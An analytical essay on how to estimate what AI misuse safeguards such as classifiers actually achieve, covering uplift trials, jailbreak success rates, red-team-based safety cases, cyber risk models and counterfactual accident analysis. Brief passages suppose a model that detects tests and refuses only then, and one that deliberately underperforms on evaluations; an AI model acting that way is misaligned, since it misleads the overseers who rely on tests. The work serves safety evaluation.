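*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing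 cells (69% against 55%). After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers. The trial therefore intervened on access to AI, with the safeguard fixed at "off" in the group that had it:

P(success | do(AI access), do(classifiers off)) against P(success | do(no AI access))

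The trial puts an upper limit on a classifier's effect, though it did not measure that effect. If unprotected AI multiplies people's success rate by u, a safeguard that made the AI useless would return them to their rate without it, a cut of 1 − 1/u. The cut is at most 29% with u = 1.4 and 62% with u = 2.62, however many jailbreaks the classifier stops. A protected model could do slightly more by wasting an attacker's time. The trial used models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so u may now be larger.

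Anthropic's trial of planning skill also removed the safeguards. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists graded the plans. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives average scores of 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for people with Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 score is 2.53 times the internet-only score. But every participant made critical errors, so the ratio of scores may be very different from the ratio of successful attacks. A smaller study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested LLM assistance on computer-based tasks, with 10 novices from outside science and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds.

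To estimate the safeguard's effect directly, a trial would need a third group, with access to the protected model. The difference in outcomes between the protected and unprotected groups would then reflect everything people do in response to a refusal, such as rewording a request or looking elsewhere.

### From a success rate to a risk

The prompts in a test are not a random sample of what attackers send. Anthropic's 10,000 prompts included many of the strongest known attacks and others aimed at classifiers. Suppose 90% of the test prompts were of familiar kinds, and the classifiers cut their success rate from 90% to 1%. Suppose the other 10% were of unfamiliar kinds, and their success rate fell only from 50% to 35%. This breakdown is invented, but it reproduces the published overall success rates of 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The same classifiers would have quite different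 effects on other mixes of prompts.

| Share of attempts that are familiar | Success with classifiers off | Success with classifiers on | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in the test | 86% | 4.4% | 95% |
| 50% | 70% | 18% | 74% |
| 10% | 54% | 32% | 41% |

As with the ageing battery, the weights have to come from field data. The mix of attacks can also change in response to the safeguard. If attackers drop the familiar methods once those stop working, so that the familiar share falls from 90% to 10%, the success rate falls from 86% to 32%, a relative reduction of 63%.

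A safeguard's headline block rate sometimes covers only one kind of attempt. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That rate does not help to predict how often the classifier blocks other techniques.

Attackers also keep trying, and some switch to other systems. In the earlier calculation, this reduced a 95% block rate to a 42% cut in the share of actors who succeed. How much persistence matters depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it prioritizes stopping jailbreaks that keep working. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session, and it is less confident in its safeguards in that case.

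The next quantity is the share of harm that passes through the system. Suppose 30% of would-be attackers use an assistant that multiplies their chance of success by 1.4, and everyone else has the ordinary chance p. The average chance is then 0.7p + 0.3 × 1.4p = 1.12p. A perfect safeguard would lower it to p, a cut of about 11%.

This share changes over time, even if the safeguard does not. Anthropic proposes to rate jailbreaks partly by how far they take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist. In one of its examples, a jailbreak lets a model find a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would rate as zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

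Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model trained to refuse dangerous requests recognises 60% of test prompts as tests and refuses all of those, but answers 10% of the prompts it takes to be real. Without the training, it would answer every prompt.

| Setting | Dangerous requests answered | Apparent cut from refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.4 × 10% = 4% | 96% |
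| Deployment | 10% | 90% |

The two reductions look similar, but the model answers 2.5 times as many dangerous requests in deployment as the test suggests. Running the test with and without the training does not remove the error, because both runs take place in the test setting, where the training has a different effect than it does in deployment. A separate classifier is less exposed to this problem, provided it classifies the same text the same way wherever the text comes from.

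Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations "may be more prevalent than we believe". This limitation concerns the report's analysis of misaligned models, not of misuse, but it would also affect tests of refusal training.

### The uplift model

In May 2025, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several other organisations, published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which gives a method for combining these steps. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The example concerns a hypothetical developer that has to show that its AI assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the paper's main contribution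 is the link between red-team results and a quantitative estimate of risk.

The method starts with a set of harmful requests that threat experts consider representative. Red-team members try to get each one answered, and the developer records how many requests each person has had answered after each hour of work. Banning testers' accounts would slow the exercise, so the developer lets them continue but adds time to their scores whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves to produce E(r), the time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

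Three other functions give a novice's chance of success after investing time t: p_none with no assistant, p_pre with an unprotected assistant, and p_post with a protected one. Only p_post depends on the red team. If an actor makes Q requests per month with the unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q months, and

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In other words, safeguards delay an actor without otherwise changing the path to success. If four months of work with the unprotected assistant include 120 requests, and evading the safeguards for 120 requests takes another four months, then eight months with the protected assistant give the same chance of success as four months without safeguards. The yearly risk in each case is

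R = a × D × (the average of p(t) over the times that actors are willing to invest)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage per success. Clymer and colleagues define the uplift of the protected assistant as R(post) − R(none). (Their printed formula for R(none) contains p_pre, where their definitions require p_none.)

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts, a | Expert judgement |
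| Damage per success, D | Expert judgement |
| Time that actors are willing to invest | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with no assistant, p_none | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant, p_pre | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's capabilities |
| Requests per month, Q | Expert judgement, informed by the same tests |
| Time spent on evading safeguards, E(r) | Red-team measurements, adjusted for bans and extrapolated |

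Only the last row is mainly a measurement. As an invented example of how it affects the answer, suppose that evading the safeguards doubles the time everything takes, and that one month with the unprotected assistant gives no chance of success.

| Time invested | Share of actors | Success with no assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
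| 2 months | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.45% | 2.80% | 0.70% |

The safeguards cut success from 2.80% to 0.70%, a 75% reduction, and the assistant's uplift from 2.35 points to 0.25, an 89% reduction. The paper's output is the remaining uplift of 0.25 points, multiplied by a and D, because its claim is about whether the protected assistant is safe to release. The effect of the safeguards is a different quantity, R(pre) − R(post). The percentage reductions do not depend on a or D, which cancel out, but a claim that risk is below a threshold depends heavily on both.

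The answer is sensitive to the red team's result. In the rows below, only E(r) changes, and p_pre is interpolated linearly between its known values.

| What evading the safeguards costs | Average success with a protected assistant | Cut from 2.80% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter more time on everything | 1.96% | 30% |
| One month to find a universal jailbreak, then nothing | 1.60% | 43% |
| Twice the time for everything | 0.70% | 75% |
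| Four times the time for everything | 0.45% | 84% |

The model needs a correction for the last row, where the formula gives 0.10%. This is less than the 0.45% for actors who have no assistant, because Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests in the same order however long the evasion takes. Real actors would give up on the assistant and work without it, so p_post should never fall below p_none. In this example, that means no safeguard can cut success by more than 84%.

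Clymer and colleagues list their assumptions, say that some are false, and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. For example, they want red-team members to be more skilled than the novices they represent, and they let the testers pick the easiest requests first. Anthropic's automated attacker makes it harder to defend the assumption that the red team is more skilled. If novices can obtain similar tools, a human red team may no longer outperform them, and the 75% could become the 30% in the top row.

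Cautious estimates of risk can also exaggerate a safeguard's effect. If an expert doubles every value of p_pre to be cautious, the average with a protected assistant rises from 0.70% to 1.40%, which is a cautious estimate of the remaining risk. But the number of successes that the safeguards seem to prevent also doubles, from 2.1 to 4.2 per hundred attempts. A developer should not use the same inputs to claim how much its safeguards reduce risk.

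The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it leaves out people whom safeguards deter and people whom a capable assistant attracts. It treats attempts as independent, although one published jailbreak would help all attackers at once. Clymer and colleagues address this second problem by simulating a universal jailbreak that appears during deployment. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that can respond within one month would have time to act.

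The safety case also includes a claim that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the evaluation. The evidence for this is mostly reasoning about motives and abilities. One argument is that the AI models of early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer who follows the method now has to make that argument again for its own model. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It is useful for judging a safeguard claim mainly because the developer has to write down each parameter, so a critic can change one and see how much the conclusion changes.

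### Blocked requests and banned accounts

Developers also publish data on their safeguards in real use, such as the number of requests blocked or accounts banned. Unlike tests, these figures describe real attackers, but they are collected with the safeguard on, so they include no comparison with what would have happened without it.

Most blocked requests may be harmless. Suppose an assistant receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious, and the classifier blocks 95 of those. If it also blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, the rate for the newest Constitutional Classifiers, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of all blocked requests are malicious.

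The number of blocks also depends on how strict the developer makes the safeguard. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin", which blocks many requests that it would rather allow. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. In the example, removing 85% of the false alarms would reduce total blocks from about 5,095 to 845, while the classifier would still stop all 95 malicious requests it stopped before. A fall in blocks can therefore leave protection unchanged, and a rise can come from a stricter safeguard, more users or more attackers. The count also omits people whom the safeguard deters.

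Comparing users who have the safeguard with users who do not has the same confounding as the original classifier example. Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the classifiers, after checking who they are and why they need it. These customers are presumably less likely than the public to attempt misuse, so a lower misuse rate among them would be weak evidence of the classifiers' effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another unprotected group within a real deployment, but contractors doing paid work are also a poor stand-in for the public.

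Reports of disrupted operations have similar limits. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber attacks, fraud and biology. Only one of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Better safeguards on those models could explain this, but so could their shorter time on the market, fewer users, or attackers who are better at avoiding detection.

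Deployment records are most useful for filling gaps in test data. Cases that investigators have confirmed give a minimum number of real attempts and a rough mix of familiar and unfamiliar attacks, which can replace the guessed weights in the calculation. To learn how much the safeguard misses, a developer has to examine requests that it let through, for instance by running a slower, more accurate classifier over stored conversations. Anthropic's 2025 plans included such offline monitoring, partly to measure how often people find jailbreaks, but by February 2026 the company had given it less priority because the results had not led to enough action.

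## Checking the safeguard claims of published AI risk models

Tests measure how a safeguard changes what people can get from an AI system. To estimate how much it changes the risk of harm, an analyst must put the test results into a model of how attacks happen. Researchers have proposed several quantitative models of this kind since late 2025, mostly for cyber attacks. None of those discussed here estimates a safeguard's effect from evidence, although some claims made for them suggest they could.

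### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most detailed models come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method. The analyst chooses attack scenarios, splits each into factors, estimates the factors in a world without AI, picks benchmarks that indicate how capable an AI is, asks experts how the factors change as benchmark scores rise, and combines the answers by simulation. The result is a yearly damage figure:

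expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to state espionage. An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, such as gaining entry or moving through the victim's network.

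The no-AI baseline describes attackers who have either no AI or AI that cannot solve the easiest benchmark task considered. It is based on threat reports, case studies and one expert reviewer per scenario. SaferAI tested the review by replacing three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario with false values. The reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three but called two of them only "a little high". One of those two had been changed from 50% to 85%, which by itself would raise the estimated chance of a successful attack by 70%.

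Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They used the Delphi method, making estimates separately, discussing them, and estimating again. With ten factors and five levels of benchmark difficulty, each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

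In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised expected damage above the baseline. An AI able to solve every benchmark task raised it further. Amateur phishing had the largest increase at October 2025 capabilities. No single factor drove the increase across all scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI lowered the expected damage. Taken literally, this means that a perfect safeguard would increase the damage. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools would hinder the attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. Narrower ranges can lower the mean even if AI has no effect, because the method calculates the mean of quantities such as damage as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. If the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range of 1 to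 100, its mean is 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean is 10, and AI appears to cut damage by 57%.

The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, and in places their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. As with the uplift trials, the most that a perfect safeguard can prevent depends on how far AI multiplies the risk: at most 33% if AI multiplies it by 1.5, and 93% if by 15. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities.

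### The benchmark score as an indicator

In each network the benchmark score has no parents, and arrows run from it to the number of attackers, the stages of the attack and the damage. To fill in the tables, the experts imagine an AI that can reliably solve a given task but nothing harder, and estimate how likely attackers with full access to that AI are to complete a stage. The methodology paper encourages them to infer what else such an AI could do, rather than consider only the skills the task requires.

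Their answers therefore estimate

P(stage succeeds | do(attackers have the AI), score = x)

In this estimate, the attackers' access is an intervention and the model's score is an observation. The estimate is the right quantity for judging how dangerous a newly tested model is. It does not give the effect of changing the score, because the score is an indicator of the model's abilities, like the audit result in the earlier example of coached companies.

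Suppose attackers complete a stage 30% of the time with an AI that solves hard hacking puzzles and 10% of the time with one that can't. A developer trains its model to refuse anything that looks like a hacking puzzle. The model's score on those puzzles collapses, so the network now returns 10%, but attackers who reword their requests still succeed 30% of the time. If the developer had instead removed the underlying skill, the score would have fallen just as far and the 10% estimate would have been correct.

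The phishing scenario shows the problem most clearly. Murray and colleagues used only two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, both of which test hacking, because they had no suitable benchmark for manipulating people. In their network, making a model worse at hacking puzzles would therefore make phishing emails less effective.

Software cannot detect the error because the score has no parents in the diagram, so conditioning on it and setting it give the same answer. The analyst has to add a node for the model's ability, with arrows to the score and to the stages of the attack. The methodology paper proposes something similar as future work, to combine several benchmarks into one measure. It also warns that if a model deliberately underperforms on tests, or testers fail to bring out its full ability, the risk estimates for every scenario will be too low.

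### Whether the stages show which mitigations work

Murray and colleagues break down the chance of success in the most detail, partly because this gives "the greatest insights into the relative effects of mitigations". That is only partly right, because the breakdown helps a defender who already knows how much each measure lowers its stage's success rate, but the method does not estimate that. Suppose an attack has three stages, which succeed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, so that 4.5% of attempts succeed. Halving any stage's success rate halves the total, but a measure that takes five percentage points off a stage's success rate cuts the total by about 6%, 10% or 50%, depending on the stage.

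The cyber report calculates how much of AI's effect arises at each stage of an attack. Execution (running malicious code on the victim's machines), initial access and impact contribute most, but this ranking does not show where intervening would help most. If AI doubles the chance of one stage succeeding and leaves another at 90%, the first stage accounts for the whole increase, yet halving the chance of either would prevent the same number of successful attacks. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about AI's effect on stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time. In the ransomware scenario for small companies, collecting the victim's files succeeds 90% of the time, partly because few small companies encrypt their data. Encryption might be a good defence, but the ranking cannot show whether it is.

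The stages may also share causes. Suppose that half of attackers are skilled, and that skilled attackers get into a network 80% of the time and complete the attack from there 80% of the time. For the others the figures are 40% and 20%. Overall, 60% get in, 60% of those finish, and 36% of attempts succeed. A login safeguard lowers entry to 70% for skilled attackers and 10% for the others, so 40% now get in. The product formula keeps the second 60% and gives 24%, a cut of a third. But most of those who still get in are skilled, and the true figure is

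0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 29%

which is a cut of 19%. The methodology paper allows for a node that represents attacker skill. The cyber networks link each stage only to the previous stage and to a benchmark, although each scenario does fix the attacker's general level, which limits the error.

Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. A measure that halves the chance of success and also drives away 20% of attackers would therefore appear to cut damage by 50% instead of 60%. They left out defenders' responses to AI as well, because they thought attackers would probably adopt it faster.

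### Where an AI safeguard would enter

The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they contain no variable for safeguards. Murray and colleagues omitted this variable because recent reports showed that determined attackers could get past the safeguards of leading AI models. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

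This factor should apply only to the damage that AI adds:

damage = baseline + a × (damage with full access − baseline)

Here a is the share of attackers who get access. The factor also has to apply to each attacker as a whole. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success by 1.5 each, and a safeguard denies access to half of the attackers. Those with access do 1.5³ = 3.4 times the baseline damage and the rest do the baseline amount, so the safeguard cuts average damage from 3.4 to 2.2 times the baseline, a 35% reduction. Adjusting each factor separately to 1.25 instead gives 1.25³ = 1.95 and a 42% reduction, because it treats access as if an attacker could have it for one factor and lack it for another.

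The closest thing to an explicit safeguard variable in a 2026 risk model is a multiplier for how a company releases its AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set it to 1 for a model that the public can use through an interface. It is lower for a model restricted to approved customers and can be higher for one that anyone can download and modify. Like SaferAI's missing factor, it should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Anterola and colleagues take global cyber harm without AI to be about $500 billion a year. If AI added $50 billion (an invented figure) and restricted access halved that addition, total harm would fall from $550 billion to $525 billion, or by 4.5%. A hurried reader of their general formula could make the serious mistake of halving the whole $550 billion. Their more detailed cyber formula applies the multiplier to the additional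 attacks.

Anterola and colleagues chose the multiplier as an illustrative input, and they acknowledge that the evidence on release conditions is the weakest in their risk model. A 50% cut in AI-enabled harm would therefore be an assumption, however many calculations followed. The multiplier also combines several changes, since restricting an AI model to approved customers changes both who uses it and what they can do with it.

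### Countermeasures in the Berkeley phishing network

The January 2026 proposal by Jackson and colleagues to use Bayesian networks for cyber risk thresholds includes defences as variables. Its example is a phishing network whose outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The network includes attackers' resources, such as how well an AI writes, and defences, such as email filtering. Other defensive variables in the paper are the rate at which defenders detect attacks and how quickly they adapt. The network is an illustration, and the paper does not use it to estimate the effect of any defence.

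Jackson and colleagues describe four operations: updating on new evidence, reasoning backwards from an outcome, varying the probabilities of root nodes (variables without parents), and exploring the "what-if" scenarios described earlier. They do not define an intervention. Varying a root node's probabilities comes closest, because it is the same as intervening on that node if the diagram is right. This would work for a defence that has no parents, but not for one whose performance depends on the attackers.

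An email filter is probably in that position, because well-written emails are harder to catch. Entering "strong filtering" as evidence would then also raise the probability that the attackers' AI writes badly. The filter would therefore look more effective than it is, as safeguard S did in the example of careful developers.

In September 2026, members of both teams published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper concludes that current risk assessment practice cannot support the quantitative evaluation of mitigations. It mentions Pearl's calculus of interventions in its background on Bayesian networks, but not in its descriptions of the two proposals. It also notes that most current models assume independent parameters, seldom with good reason, and that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated.

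### The EU Code of Practice

The workshop paper also describes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls on signatories that provide the most advanced models to model systemic risks and estimate them using "state of the art" methods. The methodology paper lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Because the Code does not define "state of the art", one developer could condition and another intervene when estimating what a mitigation achieves, and both could describe their methods as state of the art while reporting figures that cannot be compared.

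A more precise requirement could follow SaferAI's procedure for setting thresholds, in which the developer works out how strong its mitigations must be to keep risk below a threshold, then measures whether they are that strong. If expected damage is $100 million a year without AI and $250 million with full access, and the threshold is $130 million, then at most (130 − 100) / (250 − 100) = 20% of attackers may get access. An outside tester could check the developer's safeguards against that 20% limit, although the three dollar figures would still come mostly from judgement.

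### Auditing a claimed 90% cut

Suppose a developer announces that its classifier cuts catastrophic misuse risk by 90%. The developer's AI model solves 60% of the tasks in a biology benchmark with the classifier off and 6% with it on, and its risk model treats risk as proportional to this score. All numbers in this audit are invented. The auditor makes eight checks in this order because each one relies on the answers before it.

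| Check | Question | Cut in risk the evidence supports so far |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Is the safeguard that somebody tested the one that customers get? | 85% |
| Population | Whose attacks, and of what kind, does the evidence cover? | 85%, for novices attempting biological attacks |
| Baseline | What is the comparison, and how much risk would remain without AI? | 46% |
| Arrows | Would changing each variable by hand change the next one? | 44% |
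| Source of each number | Did somebody measure it or judge it, and what exactly was the question? | 44% |
| Responses | What do the people whom the safeguard stops do next? | 22% |
| Shared failures | What could defeat the safeguard for many attackers at once? | 18% |
| Uncertainty | How far does the result move when the inputs change? | 1% to 64% |

The developer ran the benchmark with the classifier at its strictest setting, but customers get a looser one that refuses fewer harmless requests. At the looser setting, the model solves 9% of the tasks, an 85% reduction. The benchmark and the classifier cover only biology, and the developer's experts estimated the risk only from novices. "Catastrophic misuse" would also include cyber attacks and misuse by expert teams, so the claim has to be narrowed to biological misuse by novices.

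The experts put the yearly chance of a successful attack at 0.10% if no novices have AI help and 0.30% if all do. They think 60% of would-be attackers would use this model and the rest would use no AI. Without the classifier, the risk is 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.22%. If the classifier denied help to 85% of the model's users, the risk would be 0.118%, a cut of 46%.

The developer's model has an arrow from benchmark score to harm, which the auditor rejects because the score is an indicator, not a cause. The classifier changes whether an attacker gets help. The developer also ran a trial with 100 novices and switched the classifier on for a random half. All 50 novices without the classifier got full answers to a set of dangerous requests within 40 hours, compared with 10 of the 50 with it, an 80% reduction. Replacing the 85% with this 80% gives a risk of 0.124%, a cut of 44%.

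The trial supplies the only measured number. The others come from experts, so the auditor checks the wording of the questions they were asked. Asking how often novices who use AI succeed would mix the effect of AI with differences between novices who use it and those who don't. The developer can show that it asked what would happen if novices were given AI, so the auditor accepts the estimate.

Suppose half of the people the classifier stops would find equally good help elsewhere. The risk with the classifier is then 0.172%, a cut of 22%. Suppose also that once a year somebody publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone, and the developer takes two months to fix it. The classifier prevents nothing during those months, so the average risk is 0.18%, a cut of 18%.

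Finally, the auditor varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Source | Central value | Range | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor by which AI multiplies a novice's chance | Experts | 3 | 1.5 to 10 | 8% to 28% |
| Share of stopped attackers who find help elsewhere | Experts | 50% | 80% to 20% | 7% to 29% |
| Time each year with a working public jailbreak | Experts | 2 months | 6 months to none | 11% to 22% |
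| Share of attackers who would use this model | Experts | 60% | 30% to 90% | 13% to 21% |
| Share of users who get help despite the classifier | Trial | 20% | 34% to 10% | 15% to 20% |

The measured input affects the estimate least. A larger trial would narrow only the range in the last row, so the developer would learn more by studying where users go after the safeguard stops them. The safeguard cuts risk by about 1% if every input takes its least favourable value, and by 64% if every input takes its most favourable.

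The developer can therefore make a firm claim about access to its model but only a tentative one about risk. The strongest statement the evidence allows is: "With our classifier at the setting customers get, 10 of 50 novices obtained the biology help they sought from our model within 40 hours (95% interval 10% to 34%), compared with all 50 without it. We think the classifier lowers the yearly risk of a successful biological attack by novices, by roughly a fifth under our central assumptions and by 1% to 64% under others."

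## Whether a safeguard would have prevented a past incident

After an accident, investigators and courts want to know whether a missing safeguard would have prevented it. This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. Answering it means keeping everything known about that case, including that the harm occurred, and changing only the safeguard, whereas conditioning and intervening give risks across many deployments. Assessments of past events at nuclear plants instead estimate how close a known failure brought the plant to core damage.

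Accident reports usually state without qualification whether a safeguard would have prevented the accident. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues cite the US investigation of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which implied that better pilot training would have avoided the crash. Critics object that such statements reduce a complicated event to a single chain of causes. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues accept the criticism and propose calculating a probability instead.

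### Three steps and a twin network

Their illustration has three variables: maintenance, a safety barrier and a system failure. The numbers below are invented for a case where maintenance affects the system both through the barrier and in other ways.

| Maintenance | Share of sites | Barrier fails | System fails if the barrier fails | System fails if the barrier works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
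| Good | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

At one site, both the barrier and the system failed. Pearl's method has three steps for working out what would have happened if the barrier had worked.

1. Update on the facts. Poor maintenance and both failures occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.040, and good maintenance and both failures with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008. The chance that this site had poor maintenance is therefore 0.040 / 0.048 = 83%, up from 20%.
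2. Set the safeguard. The analyst fixes the barrier at "works" and deletes the arrow into it, as for any intervention.
3. Predict. The system would still have failed with probability 0.833 × 10% + 0.167 × 1% = 8.5%.

A working barrier would thus have prevented the failure with probability 91.5%. The remaining 8.5% chance of failure is much higher than the 2.8% risk if the barrier were made to work at every site, because the accident is evidence that this site was badly maintained.

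A twin network carries out the three steps in one diagram. It has two copies of the barrier and the system, one for what happened and one for what might have happened, which share a maintenance variable. The analyst enters both failures in the factual copy and sets the barrier in the other copy to "works". Ordinary software then infers from the factual copy back to maintenance and forward to the system in the other copy, which gives the 8.5%.

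### The Sun Prairie gas explosion

In July 2018 the contractor VC Tech hit a gas main while drilling to lay fibre-optic cable in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin. About an hour later the leaked gas exploded, killing one person, injuring eight and causing about $20 million of damage. State law requires excavators to give notice before they dig so that somebody can mark the buried pipes. VC Tech had not given notice and relied on marks that another company, USIC, had made a month earlier for a different contractor.

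VC Tech argued that those marks were wrong, which nobody could confirm or refute. USIC replied that careful digging would have avoided the pipe even if the marks were wrong. The US workplace safety regulator held VC Tech and the firm that hired it liable for the missing notification, and the federal pipeline regulator named the missing notification as the root cause.

Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues examined the accident with a network of excavation risks, which they had reduced from 64 variables to 23. They entered the known facts, such as that the excavator was a professional, the pipe was under pavement and no notification had been given, and calculated a 25.8% chance of hitting the pipe. They then used twin networks, which included the hit as a fact, to test four alternatives.

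| What the alternative sets | Chance of hitting the pipe |
|---|---|
| VC Tech gives notice | 10.4% |
| The marks are wrong | 68.0% |
| The marks are wrong, but VC Tech gives notice | 11.9% |
| The marks are wrong, but VC Tech digs test holes to check them and then keeps its distance | 60.8% |

The first alternative supports the official finding. The last contradicts USIC, because the two digging practices that most affected the result would barely have helped if the marks were wrong. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues conclude that the industry needs safeguards beyond its current practices, whereas the official investigations stopped at the missing notification.

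They describe a notification as cutting the chance of a hit from 25.8% to 10.4%. But that difference does not measure the effect of giving notice, because the 10.4% takes into account that the hit happened and the 25.8% is a forecast that does not. None of the four alternatives tests VC Tech's defence that wrong marks caused the hit, because none sets the marks to "correct". It is also hard to see why notice would help so much when the marks stay wrong, since its main purpose is to get the pipes marked. Because the model ends at the hit, it cannot show whether shutting off the gas or evacuating the area in the following hour would have saved lives.

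### Why the network leaves the answer open

The twin network for the barrier gives the wrong answer even when nothing is changed. If the analyst sets the barrier in the second copy to "failed", as it was in fact, the system should fail with certainty, but the network gives a probability of 0.833 × 40% + 0.167 × 10% = 35%. The two copies share their maintenance but not the chance events that decide whether a badly maintained system fails on a given day, so the network draws those events again for the second copy.

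Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, give a similar counterexample and credit Beckers with finding the problem in 2023. Pearl's three steps are correct for functional models, in which each variable is an exact function of its parents and some chance variables, so the first step can also update the chance variables. The steps can fail for Bayesian networks, whose tables contain only probabilities, although Pearl wrote that they work there too.

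The software package bnlearn avoids the flaw by converting the network into a functional model and letting both copies share the chance variables, but its output still needs checking. In its ten-variable example, the eighth variable does not affect the ninth, so changing the eighth from its observed 6.9 to 4.2 should leave the probability that the ninth is below 3 at 0.13. The documentation gives 0.20, probably because of the sampling method.

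Converting a network into a functional model requires knowing the functions, and many different functions can fit the same probability tables. In the misuse-classifier example, high-hazard deployments suffer serious misuse 20% of the time without a classifier and 8% of the time with one. At least two mechanisms could produce those rates. In mechanism A, the classifier prevents some misuse and never causes any. In mechanism B, it stops every attacker who would have succeeded without it, but attracts others who enjoy defeating classifiers.

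| When misuse occurs | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| With or without a classifier | 8 | 0 |
| Only without a classifier | 12 | 20 |
| Only with a classifier | 0 | 8 |
| Never | 80 | 72 |
| Total without a classifier | 20 | 20 |
| Total with a classifier | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that a classifier would have prevented misuse that happened without one | 12 / 20 = 60% | 20 / 20 = 100% |

The mechanisms imply the same incident rates under every intervention, so even a very large randomised trial could not distinguish them. Nobody can observe the same deployment in the same year both with and without a classifier. From the two rates, the analyst can conclude only that the probability that the classifier would have prevented the incident is between 60% and 100%.

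The lower end is the relative risk reduction, which is the right answer if the safeguard never causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. For Sun Prairie, if the risk with notice is roughly 10.4%, the lower end is 1 − 10.4 / 25.8 = 60%. The twin network gave 89.6%.

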